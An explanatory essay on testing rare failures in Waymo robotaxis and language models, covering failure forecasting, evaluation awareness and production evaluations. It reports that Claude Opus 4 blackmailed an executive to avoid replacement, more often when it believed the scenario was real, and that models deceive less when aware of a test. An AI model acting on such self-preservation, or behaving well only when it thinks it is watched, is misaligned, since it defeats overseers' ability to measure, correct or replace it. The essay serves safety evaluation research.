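The case can't show how many situations would have been enough, because the number of encounters and the design of Waymo's tests are missing, and at least one failure came from a remote assistant. But after 100 million miles, a routine software change made the cars fail in a situation they met every day. This suggests that even extensive driving doesn't remove the need to test each known danger separately.

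### Failures that appear once in a million requests

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Developers often test a model on a few thousand dangerous or misleading prompts before release. If it handles 3,000 independent prompts correctly, its failure rate on such prompts is below one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. But a popular model may receive hundreds of millions of requests a day. If it gives usable instructions for a poison once in a million requests, it does so 100 times in every 100 million. A test of 3,000 requests drawn from the same traffic would have a 0.3% chance of including at least one of these failures.

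Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way around this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. They therefore estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful output, instead of recording whether a single answer was harmful. They can calculate this for a specific output from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, and estimate it for a broader kind of behaviour by having the model answer the prompt many times.

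A test can therefore supply information even if no failure occurs in it. A thousand prompts may all get harmless answers, while the probabilities behind those answers range from practically zero to one in a million. The forecast uses the prompts at the dangerous end of this range. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, which road engineers use to extrapolate from near misses to crashes, suggests how the highest scores should behave. Among them, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in roughly a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

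In practice this means that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, ln(1/*p*) for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has one in a million. The logarithm has shrunk to two-thirds of its former size, so the forecast continues like this:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
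|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 million (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who looked only at the answers to the first 1,000 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. According to the forecast, a million prompts will probably include at least one that produces the harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts.

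Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power. They made each forecast from a small sample and compared it with measurements on a sample up to 1,000 times as large. Most forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. This is imprecise compared with crash statistics, but far more useful than a test that found no failures.

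The method depends on the slope of the line, which is estimated from a handful of extreme prompts. If the logarithm in the example shrank to 75% of its value at each step instead of 67%, the last figure would be about one in 340 instead of one in 60. The method also requires that the line stay straight beyond the test and that the test prompts resemble those people will send. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source, so they tested whether the line stays straight but not whether the test prompts resemble those in real use.

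Resemblance is the harder condition to meet because people who want a dangerous answer vary the prompts that nearly worked and share those that did. A new trick may spread to thousands of users in a day. In driving terms, the operational profile changes in response to the system. The forecast is therefore probably most reliable for accidental failures with ordinary users and least reliable for deliberate misuse.

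### Models that recognise a test

A statistical forecast also requires the model to behave the same way in a test as in use. A pedestrian detector can be expected to do this, but a language model can detect signs that a conversation is artificial, such as an implausibly neat dilemma or a company with an invented name, and may behave differently as a result.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and conversations from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Human judges scored 0.92. A later model could easily do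 better than one from 2025.

Being able to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In the Anthropic study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a model working as an email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of cases when it wrote that it thought the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the same details of a conversation may have influenced both the model's belief and its behaviour.

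Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the cause more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers changed the parts of that reasoning about being tested. As a result, the model acted deceptively less often when it was more aware of a test, and more often when it was less aware.

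If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate. Suppose a model fails in one critical request in 1,000 in use, but recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test is then one in 10,000. The chance that it gets through 3,000 test prompts without failing is 74%, when it would be 5% if the model behaved as it does in use. With 30,000 prompts, the model will probably fail a few times, but the measured rate will still be ten times too low. Jones and colleagues' method would have the same problem, because it would extrapolate from these misleading test results.

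One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes taking past conversations with users, removing identifying details and having a new model write the next answer. These prompts contain few of the clues that let a model recognize an artificial test, and they occur in roughly the proportions of the operational profile. The method has the same weakness as replaying recorded drives on new driving software. The user in the recording was responding to the old model, and a conversation with the new one might have gone differently. The method also can't supply examples of requests that nobody has made yet.

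### Predictions made before release

The simplest way to find out whether test results hold up is to publish a predicted failure rate before release and compare it with the rate in use. Developers have very rarely done this.

Before most of its driverless miles, Waymo simulated its software in dangerous situations and compared the result with a model of a human driver who is always alert. According to The Robot Report, the software prevented 75% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 62% and 84% for the modeled human. Waymo's later record on the road, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones, seems to strongly confirm the simulation results.

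The simulated and on-road figures measure different things, however. Waymo staged many of the situations on a test track, then changed the speeds and positions in simulation to make a collision likely (Waymo, 2022). The simulation therefore measured how the car responds once it is in danger, while the crash rate on the road also depends on how often the car gets into danger. A car could match its simulated result and still do better on the road by getting into danger less often, or worse by causing conflicts that human drivers don't. Waymo didn't present the simulated figures as a forecast of its crash rate, so a result of 60% or 95% on the road would not have contradicted those figures.

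Waymo describes its road record as a check on the safety case it made before release. Outsiders can't repeat that check because the thresholds in the safety case are internal. IIHS could calculate crash rates for Waymo but not for other robotaxi companies, because the others didn't give the number of miles their cars had driven without a human driver.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts about language models that could have failed, but the later measurements came from larger tests, not from users. The claim that outsiders could check most easily came from Waymo, which told the Austin school district on 5 November 2025 that its updates would stop its cars from passing school buses. The claim was dated and concerned one situation, and cameras on 519 buses were recording the outcome. The district counted five more violations in the next 15 days.
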